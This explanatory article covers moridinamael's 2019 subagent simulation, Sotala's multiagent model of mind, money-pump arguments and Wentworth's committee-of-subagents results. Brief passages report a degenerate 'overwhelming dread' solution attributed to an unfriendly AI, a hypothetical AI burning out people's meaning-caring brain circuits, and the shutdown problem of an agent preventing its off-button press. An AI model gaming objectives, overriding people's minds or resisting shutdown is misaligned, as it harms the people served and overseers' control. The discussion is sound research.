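# "Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents" and subagent models of mind

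## Models of the mind as many subagents, up to spring 2019

The pseudonymous writer moridinamael published the essay *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* on 10 May 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay is built around a small computer simulation in which several competing goals pull a point around a plane. moridinamael compares the point's paths with the way people work, avoid things and get distracted.

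The essay builds on an older idea that a human mind is more like a crowd of parts with separate aims than one agent with a single set of aims. These parts are usually called "subagents". A subagent is a part of a mind or system that people can usefully describe as having its own goal or beliefs. This description is a convenience and doesn't imply that there is a small person inside the head.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a much-quoted example in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He was trying to concentrate on a problem but was growing bored and sleepy. He then imagined that a competitor, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first, and his anger kept him working for a while. The fantasy worked even though, as Minsky noticed, Challenger had never been interested in problems of this sort. In Minsky's terms, his "agency for Work exploited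 Anger to stop Sleep".

Minsky gave an evolutionary explanation for why one part of the mind can't directly control another. If Work could turn off Sleep, people would quickly wear out their bodies, and if it could switch on Anger, they would fight all the time. He concluded that evolution must have removed the direct connections, so that one part can influence another only indirectly, through means such as fantasies and promised rewards. He based this argument on plausibility, with no experiment to support it. Later writers nonetheless kept its main feature, that no part can seize control of all the others.

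Writers on LessWrong had been exploring the idea for a decade by 2019. The forum's index page, *Subagents*, lists Wei Dai's "master-slave model" of human preferences, from December 2009, and Scott Alexander's expansion of it, from August 2010. The version that moridinamael had in mind was newer and much more detailed.

### Sotala's model

Kaj Sotala's *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019) began in January by criticizing the usual picture of people as agents who have goals and act on their beliefs to reach them. Sotala called this picture a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to affect the result. His posts over the next three months tried to supply those details.

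Sotala's model starts with global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience that he took from Stanislas Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*. According to the theory, many brain systems work in parallel and compete to put information into a shared "workspace". The workspace holds about one item at a time, which becomes available to all the other systems and is what the person is conscious of. In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, from 2 March 2019, Sotala illustrates this with an imaginary robot. One subagent puts a message in the workspace that sensor 62 reports rain. A second subagent, which stores facts about sensors, responds that the sensor's readings are reliable 38% of the time. A third combines the two messages into a 38% chance of rain. The subagents make this inference through messages in the workspace, so none of them needs access to another's inner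 workings.

The second layer came from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a school of psychotherapy in which clients get to know different "parts" of themselves. Some parts, called exiles, carry memories of past trauma, and others, called protectors, keep those memories out of consciousness and keep the person away from anything that resembles the original trauma. Sotala added a "default planning subagent", which looks for the best thing to do and does it unless a protector overrides it. IFS had at first sounded fake to him, and in his January post on it he tried to rebuild these kinds of parts from mechanisms already familiar in machine learning.

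Eric, an invented character in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, which Sotala published on 25 March, illustrates how protectors accumulate. Eric grows up in a home where disagreeing with people is unsafe, so he develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he promises too much and has no time left for himself, but saying no still feels dangerous, so a second protector steers him away from situations where somebody might ask him for something. People still find him and ask, and a third protector brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him a respectable excuse for failing to deliver. In time, people stop giving him anything important to do.

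Sotala claims that each new protector deals with a problem the previous arrangement caused, so the tower as a whole does keep Eric out of situations his mind has learned to treat as catastrophic, though to Eric it presumably feels like plain dysfunction. The tower can fail badly in a very stressful environment, or in one it no longer suits, because one protector sets off the next and leaves no room for planning. Sotala describes a way out, which is to return to the original memory and re-examine it. If refusing a request no longer brings punishment, the protector can relax.

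Sotala returned to neuroscience to explain which part controls behavior at a given moment. He focused on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Brain systems often produce conflicting motor commands, but only one at a time can reach the muscles. In a model he draws from papers by Redgrave (2007) and McHaffie (2005), each system sends the basal ganglia competing "bids" for or against an action. Signals from the basal ganglia then inhibit the systems with weaker bids until one action dominates. Sotala's example is a diner in a restaurant at Jurassic Park. At first the hunger system's bid is strongest, so the threat system is inhibited. When two velociraptors charge in through the window, the threat system's bid for running away rises sharply, the hunger system is inhibited instead, and the diner gets up and runs.

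The same model covers habits. Sotala describes his own habit of looking at his phone when bored, although he thinks letting his mind wander gave him more ideas and motivation. In the model, the habit is a subagent that responds to boredom by bidding to look at the phone, and past rewards have strengthened that bid. To replace the habit, he first has to notice the intention as it forms, which gives slower, goal-directed systems a chance to bid for something else. If the alternative feels better, reinforcement learning gradually strengthens the bid for it until it wins without those systems' help.

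This leads to his account of akrasia, the Greek name for acting against one's own better judgment. When someone picks up the phone despite "knowing better," only some of their subsystems are convinced that they should change. Sotala thinks the unconvinced ones often have good reasons. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while the evidence against it comes from other people's studies. Using his phone usually gives him worse results than daydreaming, but he occasionally finds an article that gives him a new idea. On his account, people do change their behavior when the system as a whole considers the new course likely enough to be better, no heavily weighted protector blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it.

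Some layers of this model have stronger support than others. The workspace and the competition for action rest on experimental neuroscience, though Sotala presents the bidding scheme as one model among others and says that researchers only partly understand what happens when a compulsion wins. Laboratory evidence also supports the split between habitual and goal-directed control. For instance, rats under chronic stress keep performing a learned response after the value of its outcome has changed. Protectors and exiles are ideas from therapy. The evidence for blending, the IFS term Sotala uses for the state in which a subagent's output feels like a plain fact about the world, comes largely from therapy, meditation and self-observation. He acknowledges that an untrained observer sees little. When he began checking what had been on his mind a second earlier, he found that he normally forgot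 roughly 95% of his thoughts on a walk.

Sotala made the connections between the layers himself. Meditation teachers speak of subminds, IFS therapists of parts and workspace theorists of brain systems, and he calls all of these "subagents" for consistency. The shared word makes it easy to assume that the three literatures describe the same things. He infers, for example, that protectors are subsystems with especially heavy bids in the basal ganglia, but cites no experiment for this. Readers also questioned the therapeutic side. The moderator who selected the March post for wider attention doubted that a rabbit re-processes painful memories, since its fear of open fields could just fade with experience. Another commenter replied that researchers first found memory reconsolidation, a process in which recalled memories become open to change, in rats.

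### How a crowd of parts could act coherently

A mind made of subagents has a problem that a single agent doesn't, because many ways of combining several agents' preferences don't produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three subagents choose a pizza by majority vote. The first ranks onion above pineapple above mushroom, the second ranks pineapple above mushroom above onion, and the third ranks mushroom above onion above pineapple. Two of the three then prefer onion to pineapple, two prefer pineapple to mushroom, and two prefer mushroom to onion, so the group's preferences are circular even though each subagent's ranking is consistent.

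Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, used the same circle to explain what is wrong with such preferences in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose the agent has a slice of mushroom pizza and will pay one cent for any swap it prefers. It pays a cent to change mushroom for pineapple, another to change pineapple for onion, and a third to change onion for mushroom. It then has its original slice and three cents less. A hundred rounds would cost it three dollars. (Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, but the agent still loses money every round.) Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a similar example, in which a dean in 1955 charges a new professor $20 to exchange a job contract for one the professor prefers.

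No set of numbers can represent the agent's tastes. If *u* stands for how much it likes each pizza, its choices require

*u*(onion) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushroom) > *u*(onion),

and so onion would have to score higher than itself. An agent whose choices do fit such numbers has a utility function, a single scale that ranks all outcomes, so that the agent always prefers the higher-ranked one. A coherence argument says that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will do worse by its own lights, as the pizza buyer does when it could have kept both its slice and its money. The argument leaves taste alone. There are six ways to rank three pizzas strictly from best to worst, and any of them stops this pump.

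The pizza buyer could reply that each swap was worth a cent by its own preferences, and that the lost money shouldn't count against those preferences if the three improvements don't count for them. The argument against circular preferences has force for an agent that sees the loss as a reason to change. An agent can also lack a utility function without having circular preferences. In *Why Subagents?*, published in August 2019, John Wentworth considered preferences that leave some options unranked.

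When outcomes are uncertain, the agent needs expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In Yudkowsky's example, an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and toss a coin, giving the agent an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, so the agent should give up the apple.

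Sotala answers the problem of the crowd by proposing that competing bids approximate this sum without any part of the brain calculating it. The strength of a bid reflects the subsystem's estimate of the probability that an action is best. Separate mechanisms then give more weight to subsystems with more important concerns, so immediate survival, for example, outranks creative exploration. Some invented numbers show how this would work for Eric. His planner is 90% sure that he should refuse a request, and its concern, a free evening, has a weight of 4, so its weighted bid is 3.6. His protector sees only a 5% chance that refusing will end in disaster, but disaster has a weight of 100, so its weighted bid is 5 and Eric says yes again.

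This scheme would escape the voting trap if the weights stayed fixed, because adding up weighted scores gives each pizza one number, and a ranking by number cannot run in a circle. But Sotala's weights change with how important each concern is in the situation at hand. A person may therefore rank the same options differently when frightened than when hungry, and nothing in his account rules out that moving between the two states leads the person around a circle of choices and leaves them worse off. He claims only that the result is "something like" a utility calculation, in which evolution and culture set the utilities to serve genetic fitness on average, and this can differ a good deal from what the person wants.

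Sotala also defines coherence more loosely than Yudkowsky does. He considers an agent coherent if it switches to a better strategy for its goals once it becomes aware of one. He argues that people mostly pass this test. For example, someone who is told that doing the chores in another order would save time will probably just do it. The theory becomes difficult to test when a person sees the better strategy and still doesn't switch. It attributes the failure to a subagent that remained unconvinced and had enough weight to prevail, but Sotala offers no way to measure that weight except by looking at what the person did.

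### Lippman's goal-like objects

In a comment under the March post, moridinamael first asked what the model implied for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Moridinamael argued that if people consist of conflicting subagents, a solution would have to respect the conflict. This was also encouraging, because several fairly simple competing utility functions might be easier to determine than one extremely complicated function for the whole person.

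In the same comment, moridinamael then turned to "Folding", Mark Lippman's body of writing on the basic units of mental life, and summarized four of these units. Belief-like objects are expectations, whether or not the person could put them into words. Goal-like objects are states the person finds desirable. Affordances are representations, called up by the context, of what one could do right now, and intention-like objects are plans that connect immediate intentions to goals through affordances. In this account, everything else in thinking arises from the interaction of these units. moridinamael guessed that fish and perhaps even worms have simple versions of them.

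On this view, subagents arise from more basic parts of the mind. Eric would have a belief-like object, roughly the expectation that refusing people leads to pain, and a general background process that steers him away from expected suffering. What feels like his first protector would be that process acting on that expectation. Moridinamael thought the two descriptions were much the same, and that Lippman's might be closer to the underlying mechanism, "or maybe not".

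Another reader of Sotala's series objected more sharply that dividing a person into many smaller people explains nothing, since the same ideas can be restated without any parts. The reply was that Sotala's subagents are much simpler than people. They try to bring about or prevent something by sending objects into consciousness, and they learn from how well that works. Lippman's scheme makes the subagents simpler still. Sotala found it very plausible and noted that he had already treated competing habits within a single learning system as separate subagents. But he did not know how to test one possibility against the other, and he left that part of his model undefined.

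The vocabulary carried over into the simulation. moridinamael calls its parts "goal-like subagents" and jokingly blames Sotala, Alexander and Lippman for the unwieldy phrase. Each subagent is little more than a single preference about where the point should go.

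## The 2019 simulation and what its runs showed

In *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, the agent is a point on a plane that also contains various objects and sometimes other agents. It starts with no preferences, and moridinamael then attaches subagents that may draw it to a certain region or keep it away from a certain spot.

### How the point chooses a move

At each timestep, the program generates ten random moves, each one unit long. Every subagent reports a valence for each move, meaning how good or bad the move would be for that subagent's goal. The program then makes the move that received the highest valence from any single subagent. Because this rule is winner-take-all, two subagents that both favor going left can't pool their reports to outweigh a stronger report from a third.

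When the point comes within a set distance of a goal, that goal's subagent becomes satisfied and the next-strongest one takes over. Satisfaction usually wears off at a speed moridinamael can set for each subagent, so some goals attract the point again after a few timesteps while others stay satisfied for good. The point doesn't learn, and its subagents always judge the value of a move correctly.

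This description doesn't fully explain avoidance. A subagent that steers the point away from something presumably reports negative valences for moves that bring it closer. But if the highest valence always wins, a negative valence can never beat a positive one, and the point should move straight through anything a subagent is meant to avoid whenever a goal lies on the other side. In one run it doesn't, and moridinamael explains this by saying the negative valence is "too high", without saying how the program weighs it against the positive ones.

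At least two rules would produce the right behavior. The program could score each move by its strongest report, good or bad, and pick the move with the best score. If a goal-seeking subagent reports +12 for a step and the avoiding subagent reports −9, the step scores +12 and the aversion makes no difference. If the aversion grows to −30, the step scores −30 and the point will take almost any other move. Alternatively, the avoiding subagent could report a positive valence for moves away from the disliked object. The essay doesn't specify which rule the program uses, if either.

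### The runs

In the baseline run, three subagents pull the point toward three green circles arranged in a triangle, and a fourth mildly prefers to avoid a red circle. When the point reaches a green circle, the pull toward that circle weakens and the point heads for another. By the time it has visited the others, the first has regained its pull, so the point keeps moving around the triangle, sometimes in a regular circuit and sometimes doubling back. moridinamael plots the path as dots whose color changes slowly with time.

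moridinamael then strengthens the aversion to the red circle. Above a certain threshold the point stops visiting the top green circle, because getting there would mean passing too close to the red one. The subagent for the top circle is still present, but it never gets satisfied. moridinamael calls this an "ugh field", LessWrong slang for a subject so unpleasant that people flinch from thinking about it. The essay compares it to the way a trivial inconvenience can kill someone's motivation for a thing they do want, and suggests getting around the obstacle by way of some intermediate goal.

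The smartphone run has the opposite problem. moridinamael ties a mildly rewarding object to the point's position, so it is always nearby, and makes the satisfaction from it short-lived. The point stops moving in regular circuits and instead zigzags, gets stuck, and often goes back to a goal it has just reached.

Some invented numbers show how such a weak goal can win. Suppose each subagent scores its goal by subtracting the distance to it from its value. The main goals are worth 20 each, while the phone is worth 8 and is always 2 units away, so it scores 6. It then beats any main goal more than 14 units away. The point would be most easily distracted on the long stretches between goals. If it lingers there long enough, the goal it just left regains its pull and may draw it back. moridinamael concludes from the two runs that both the agents and people are extremely sensitive to how close something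 is, and that even a weak subagent can drive behavior if it never goes away.

For the next run, moridinamael adds a preference for moving around a lot. Every step is the same length, so this presumably means getting away from recent positions, though the essay doesn't say so. A strong preference makes the path chaotic, and even a moderate one causes erratic swerves. moridinamael's readings of the result include agitation, ADHD, anxiety and too much coffee. Some restlessness could also be useful, because an agent without it might never discover new goals.

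Looking further ahead made no clear difference to the agent's path. moridinamael compared a red agent that looked two moves ahead with a blue one that looked one move ahead, and couldn't tell whether the red path was slightly tighter. This isn't very surprising, because on open ground the best first step toward a goal is much the same whether the agent plans one step or two. The second step should matter mainly near an obstacle. moridinamael suspects that people don't look ahead much either and mostly do whatever promises the highest valence right now. The run does little to support this, since even an agent that planned well would probably have moved the same way with no obstacles to avoid.

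Agents can also have preferences about each other, and these follow the same rules as preferences about places. For the picture titled "Lovers", moridinamael gave two agents an overwhelming and permanent preference for each other's company. In "Healthy Friendship", the preference is weaker and the agents have partly overlapping goals. Both are drawn to the top target, but one also visits the right target and the other the left.

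The last of these runs adds a powerful new goal at the top right of the baseline arrangement. The point stops following its circuit and spends its time on the new goal. moridinamael thinks one of the main reasons people fail at their goals is that they keep generating new ones, which compete with the old ones for time and attention.

The only evidence here is pictures of paths. moridinamael doesn't report how many times the point visited each circle, how long a circuit took, or how much the paths varied between runs of the same setup with different random moves. This hardly matters for some of the larger differences, such as that between a point that never reaches the top circle and one that keeps returning to it. But the claim that the phone makes the point less productive is about degree, and counting the goals reached per thousand steps, with and without the phone, would have tested it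 directly.

### Why adding the reports fails

The simulation uses winner-take-all, although two good reasons for doing something might seem to count for more than one. When moridinamael tried adding the valences instead, the point settled in one spot and stayed there. The essay calls this a local minimum, a term from optimization for a place where every small step makes things worse.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Three goals are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 8.66), the corners of a triangle with sides of length 10. Each unsatisfied goal outputs 20 minus its distance from the point. The point starts at the center of the triangle, and one possible move is a step toward the first goal.

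| Position | First goal | Second goal | Third goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the center | 14.23 | 14.23 | 14.23 | 42.68 |
| One step toward the first goal | 15.23 | 13.67 | 13.67 | 42.56 |

Under winner-take-all, only the highest report matters, and it rises from 14.23 to 15.23, so the point takes the step. Under the summing rule, the first goal gains 1 while the other two lose about 0.56 each, so the total falls slightly and the point stays put. A step in any other direction also lowers the total. (If the program forces the point to take one of its ten moves anyway, it will jitter around the center.) Since the point never gets near a goal, no subagent is ever satisfied, the reports never change, and the deadlock is permanent.

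Winner-take-all escapes because the point can ignore two goals for long enough to reach the third. Suppose the point reaches the first goal, whose pull then drops to zero for a while. The other two are each 10 units away and have a pull of 10, so a random difference between the available moves sends the point toward one of them, say the second. When it arrives, the third goal is 10 units away. If the first has recovered only half its pull, the third wins by 10 to 5 and the point continues the circuit. If the first has recovered fully, the two tie at 10 and the point may double back. The baseline run had these two kinds of path.

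But summing fails here partly because of the formula. Suppose each goal's valence is 100 divided by its distance, so that its pull grows steeply at close range. The total at the center is 51.96, and one step toward the first goal raises it to 52.53, so under the summing rule the point takes the step and can go on to reach the goal. moridinamael's result therefore depends on how valence falls off with distance, and it doesn't show that subagents can never pool their support. The essay's text gives no formula for valence. A commenter familiar with dynamical systems similarly said that the point gets stuck because the system is otherwise linear.

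moridinamael was in any case agnostic about which rule brains follow. People do seem to get stuck sometimes, but a winner-take-all agent can look stuck too, if unpleasant things surround it and no goal nearby is attractive enough to draw it out. Two good reasons for an action also feel more motivating than one, which suggests that subagents can gang up. They can't simply add, though, because thinking of 2,000 reasons to go to the gym isn't 2,000 times as compelling as thinking of one.

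### Minimizing "suffering"

Under winner-take-all, most subagents lose at any given moment. moridinamael tried adding up the valences of all the goals the point was ignoring and calling the total "suffering", on the theory that people suffer when they want incompatible things, or when they want something and know they can't work toward it. In the three-goal example, a point at the center follows one goal and ignores two goals with valences of 14.23 each, so its suffering is about 28.5.

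moridinamael then used a random search to look for one new goal that would minimize the point's total suffering over its lifetime. The most stable solution was to add an object of overwhelming dread. The point flees from it forever and soon gets so far from its other goals that they barely pull on it, which leaves very little to ignore. In the example, a point 20 units from every goal would get reports of zero from all three, and its suffering would be zero as well. The flight even counts as a kind of success, since the point is always getting farther from what it dreads. moridinamael filed this under "degenerate solutions that an unfriendly AI would probably come up with".

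The problem is that the measure counts only frustrated wants, not satisfied ones. The search can lower it either by helping the point reach its goals or by taking the point away from everything it might want, and the second turned out to be easier. moridinamael thought that a better definition of suffering might lead to more interesting solutions.

Two readers recognized the result from human life. One compared it to severely traumatized people, who partly shut down and stop feeling or wanting anything, but added that people usually have a desire to stay alive that counteracts this, which the agents lacked. The other had been through a depression in which every action felt so aversive that they stopped wanting anything. Their mood tracker entries from that period were "neutral", although the depression was worse than at times when the entries were negative. Self-recorded mood can apparently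 fail in much the same way as moridinamael's measure.

### What the simulation leaves out, and how readers took it

moridinamael most wanted to add beliefs. People are often wrong about how good or bad something will be, and the essay blames many of their problems on this. A phobia can fade when someone faces the feared thing and finds it bearable, and an ambition can fade when its fulfillment turns out to be disappointing. Neither can happen to the point, because it has no expectations that experience could correct. For the same reason the simulation can't reproduce Eric's tower of protectors in Sotala's March post. Each of Eric's protectors is something he learned, whereas moridinamael puts every aversion in by hand.

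The model also has no hierarchy of goals. A person does one more push-up to finish a workout, and finishes the workout to stay on a program that will make them strong and healthy. moridinamael guessed that distant goals like health produce nearer, more concrete ones, and suggested letting subagents create new goals and give those goals some of the subagents' own valence. This would make the subagents cleverer without making the agent more complex.

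The project was meant to prove some assumptions about the subagent model, but moridinamael concluded that it hadn't, and that perhaps no simulation of this kind could prove anything about human psychology. The agents looked happy when they were busy with their goals and unhappy when something got in their way, but moridinamael called this impression "pure projection". moridinamael did find that their own motivation made more sense after they had spent a long time thinking in terms of subagents.

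Readers liked the essay, mostly for its method. LessWrong's moderators curated it (selected it for wider attention), and the moderator who announced this saw a lot of value in running such simulations but advised against taking their results at face value. Another reader said that the runs weren't strong evidence that people are made of subagents, but did show that some arrangement of subagents can produce familiar human behavior, which seems about right. The essay tied for 88th place among the 116 posts that 88 voters assessed in LessWrong's *2019 Review*.

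The simulation reminded one commenter of Braitenberg vehicles, imaginary machines that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described in the 1980s. Their sensors connect directly to their motors, and a few changes to the wiring are enough for an observer to say that they fear a light or love it. The comparison is favorable, but it also suggests a weakness, since observers see much more in Braitenberg's machines than the wiring contains and may do the same with the simulation.

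The commenter on dynamical systems suggested studying the point with standard mathematics, which would mean looking for the positions where it comes to rest and for bifurcations, the values of a setting at which the long-run behavior changes in kind. The ugh field looks like an example of a bifurcation, since the point visits three circles below the threshold and only two above it. This analysis could locate the threshold, which can't be read from the pictures.

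A third commenter objected that the essay interprets its setups heavily, and that someone who saw only the setups wouldn't arrive at the same meanings. The smartphone run supports this objection, because the same zigzags would look like devotion if the pinned object were a small child whom the point was looking after. The commenter also noticed that the essay reverses the usual moral about going in circles. Arguments about circular preferences, such as the pizza buyer's, treat circling as wasted effort and settling on the best option as the ideal. In the essay, circling stands for a productive life, and an agent that settles down has failed.

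### One agent or several?

Sotala discussed the simulation on 14 May, four days after it appeared, in the next post of his own series. He asked whether the moving point is a single agent with several goals or a collection of subagents, and thought one could argue for either. The goals compete, but each only supplies an expected result for each move, and a central mechanism chooses the move, much as the basal ganglia do in his model of the brain.

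Sotala compared the question to one about parliaments. A parliament is in a sense one agent, which passes laws and uses a voting system to turn its members' votes into decisions. But predicting how it will vote still requires knowing how individual members influence one another and make deals. He concluded that talk of subagents is most useful when thinking of each part as having beliefs and goals makes the interactions between parts easier to follow.

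Sotala's example is a robot that can make cookies, poke its finger at a hot stove, or daydream. A subagent called "cook" votes for cookies, "masochist" votes for the stove, and "safety" cares only about keeping the finger off the stove. At first "safety" votes at random for cookies or daydreaming. Suppose each subagent has one vote and the robot breaks ties by chance. If "safety" votes for daydreaming, the three options tie and the finger ends up on the stove a third of the time. If it votes for cookies, cookies win two to one. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens its habit of voting for cookies, and an observer can say that "safety" has formed an alliance with "cook". Sotala granted that a purely mechanical description would predict the same behavior, but thought people find it easier to reason in terms of alliances.

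By this standard, the simulation is a weak case for subagents. Its parts can't learn or form alliances, and they affect each other only by winning or losing the next move, so "one agent with several goals" describes it about as well. Even so, moridinamael thought the language of subagents was more accurate for people, and asked whether anyone really "has" goals if the goals are in control.

PJ Eby, the reader who had objected that dividing a person into smaller people explains nothing, also complained that saying a part "tries" to achieve something leaves out how it tries and how it knows what to try. Sotala replied that an agent is any set of rules that people can usefully describe as having goals. Sotala's example was a thermostat, which can be described as an agent that tries to keep a room at a certain temperature or as a set of rules for switching the heating. Both descriptions lead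 to the same predictions.

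## Whether a collection of subagents has a utility function, 2019 to today

Near the end of *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, moridinamael asks which states have high utility for the moving point. At any moment, the point ranks its possible moves, but the ranking changes with its location and how satisfied each subagent is. Describing its preferences at all times therefore requires modeling every subagent separately. moridinamael thinks the same would hold for people. If humans have subagents, whatever that turns out to mean, then a "human utility function" has to cover all of them, even the stupid ones that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection.

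### Is the circuit a money pump?

At the first green circle, the point prefers the second; at the second, it prefers the third; and at the third, it prefers the first. Treated as preferences over places, these are circular, like the pizza buyer's, so no utility function over places fits them.

But the point's state includes how satisfied its subagents are as well as its position. By the time it returns to the first circle, that circle's subagent has become unsatisfied again, which the point didn't choose. The pizza buyer prefers every swap that takes it around the cycle, whereas the point's satisfaction wears off between the moves it prefers. Someone who buys lunch every day also wakes up hungry each morning with less money, but few people would call that a money pump. The point has no money, and the model has no concept of energy, so it loses nothing by going around.

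A utility function could rank whole histories instead of places, for example by counting how often the point reaches an unsatisfied goal. The point might not maximize that count, since it follows the strongest report one step at a time. It is also too easy to find a function that the point does maximize. If the description of a state includes the time, no state recurs, so preferences can't be circular and some utility function will fit any path. The important question is whether any such function is simpler than the list of subagents, and moridinamael in effect answers no.

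### Which subagents should count?

If the utility function has to cover every subagent, an AI that serves a person must decide what to do about the bad ones. In *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety*, a short post based on a draft a couple of years old, moridinamael (2021) assumes for the sake of argument that subagents are real and that a superintelligent AI can see them all. Some may resemble a toddler who wants everyone to obey it immediately, and one may be "indistinguishable from Sauron", the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*. The AI should probably ignore that one, but if it removed everything that looked selfish or animalistic, it could easily remove sex and ambition too.

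moridinamael's first idea is a kind of poll. For each subagent, the AI checks how all the others would feel if that subagent got what it wanted. It adds up the answers, perhaps weighting them by how much suffering is involved, and ignores subagents with very low scores.

Sotala's example of Eric, a man who can't say no, shows what could go wrong. The part of Eric that wants to refuse requests would face three protectors that all expect refusing to end badly. Weighting by suffering would make the protectors' answers count even more, so the AI might ignore the part Eric most needs to hear from. The result also depends on how finely the AI divides the mind, because a single fear would get three answers if the AI counted it as three subagents.

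moridinamael has a partial remedy. Some subagents rest on a belief that the person has never noticed as a belief, and they disappear once the person sees it for what it is. The AI could gently guide people toward such realizations. It shouldn't delete every subagent that new information would dissolve, though. An AI that proved life to be cosmically meaningless, and then burned out the brain circuits that care about meaning, would not have done anyone a favor.

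### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In August 2019, John Wentworth took the opposite approach, starting with preferences and deriving subagents from them. In *Why Subagents?*, he imagines an agent that can have a plain cheese pizza or one with pepperoni, mushrooms, or both. It prefers any topping to none and both toppings to one. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. They don't run in a circle, so nobody can drain the agent's money through repeated trades.

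Wentworth shows that a committee would make the same choices as an agent that refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each can veto a swap. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom would hurt the first member and swapping back would hurt the second, so the committee keeps what it has. More generally, if an agent's preferences contain no cycles and there are finitely many options, some finite committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto, will make exactly the same choices. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two in the pizza example.

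The same construction covers path-dependent preferences, which depend on how the agent reached its present state. Wentworth's example is a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. They look the same from outside, but the traveler can't move directly from one to the other and so has no preference between them. In financial markets, the distribution of wealth among traders is a hidden state of this kind. Two markets with identical prices may behave differently because different traders got rich. The satisfaction levels in moridinamael's simulation are also hidden state, since two points in the same spot will head for different circles if they have recently visited different ones.

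Wentworth took his result as theoretical support for the idea that people have subagents. He bet that a full scan of a brain would reveal several optimizers negotiating with each other rather than a single one. The theorem shows only that a committee could have made the choices. A single program with a list of permitted swaps could have made them too. Even if we knew there was a committee, we couldn't tell from its choices what each member preferred. Suppose both members like every topping, but one ranks mushroom above pepperoni and the other ranks pepperoni above mushroom. They would accept and refuse the same swaps as the two specialists.

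One reader doubted that brains require unanimity, since a majority of subagents might decide what reaches consciousness. Another replied that literal unanimity isn't necessary. If some subagents are strong enough to block a decision and we ignore the weaker ones, the rest look like a committee with vetoes. This description fits Sotala's heavily weighted protectors quite well, but the theorem no longer applies exactly.

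The three-goal example shows that the simulation is not a committee of this kind. Suppose the point is at the center of the triangle with all three goals unsatisfied. A step toward the first goal lowers the reports of the other two subagents, so both veto it. Every other step also fails, from the center or from anywhere else inside the triangle, because it takes the point farther from at least one goal. If all three goals lay ahead of the point in some direction, the whole triangle would lie ahead of it, which is impossible because the point is in the triangle. Under unanimity, the point would therefore never move.

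Adding up the reports also left the point stuck at the center, but a steeper formula for valence could free it. Under the veto rule, no formula helps as long as valence falls with distance, because a tiny loss is enough for a veto. Satisfying a goal helps only briefly, because once its subagent wants anything again, it vetoes every step away from that goal. Winner-take-all avoids this by letting two subagents lose for a while.

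### Why the committee might merge

Wentworth's committee can't make that kind of sacrifice. Four years later, he decided that this was a mistake in his argument, after Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, convinced him that incomplete preferences do lead to avoidable losses. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell present the argument with another pizza, which they have to share.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
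|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David Lorell | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David get a few offers to replace their current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and each can veto any offer. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, which would leave both better off. Before the offers arrive, they can sign a contract giving up these two vetoes. The pair then ranks the pizzas, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and has an ordinary utility function.

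The contract may need some randomness to be fair. Suppose that over 100 evenings John would have vetoed 6 changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David 18 from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 points on each of the 6 changes and lose 1 on each of the 18, leaving him 6 points worse off. So they draw lots when they sign, and David gives up his veto with a probability of one third. On average, 6 mushroom pizzas now become anchovy and 6 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. (This ignores the extra offers that the new anchovy pizzas might attract.) The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, 6 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni, and each man is 6 points better off.

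Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever the agent prefers one option to another and leaves a third unranked against both. When no three options fit this pattern, treating unranked options as equally good produces a utility function. They conclude that subagents have an incentive to keep making contracts until they behave as one utility maximizer. The 2019 pizza agent has no such contract available, because its only unranked options are pepperoni and mushroom. Utilities of 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both fit its choices well enough.

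The two authors call this an intuitive sketch and list several weak points. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which is strange unless something else, such as a designer or evolution, plans for them. They also have to agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, no set of probabilities may suit both, though bets between them could perhaps solve this. Bargaining could also fail. If people offered specific swaps, it might make sense to accept a worse pizza and trade it for a better one later. The argument would then have to use the value of holding each pizza at a given time, and the contract would have to allow for new information.

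Subagents in a human mind face a further obstacle, because they may have no way to enforce a contract even when they have an incentive to make one. Minsky's Work couldn't make a deal with Sleep and had to provoke Anger with a fantasy. Eric's protectors would probably all be better off if they relaxed together, but none of them can promise the others anything. Wentworth and Lorell tell economists that if a market has no single utility function, someone should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts. A therapist may come closest to playing that role for a mind.

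### Keeping preferences incomplete

Wentworth had returned to the question because of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem: designing a capable AI agent that shuts down when people press a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. If agents tend to complete their preferences, the proposal may not work.

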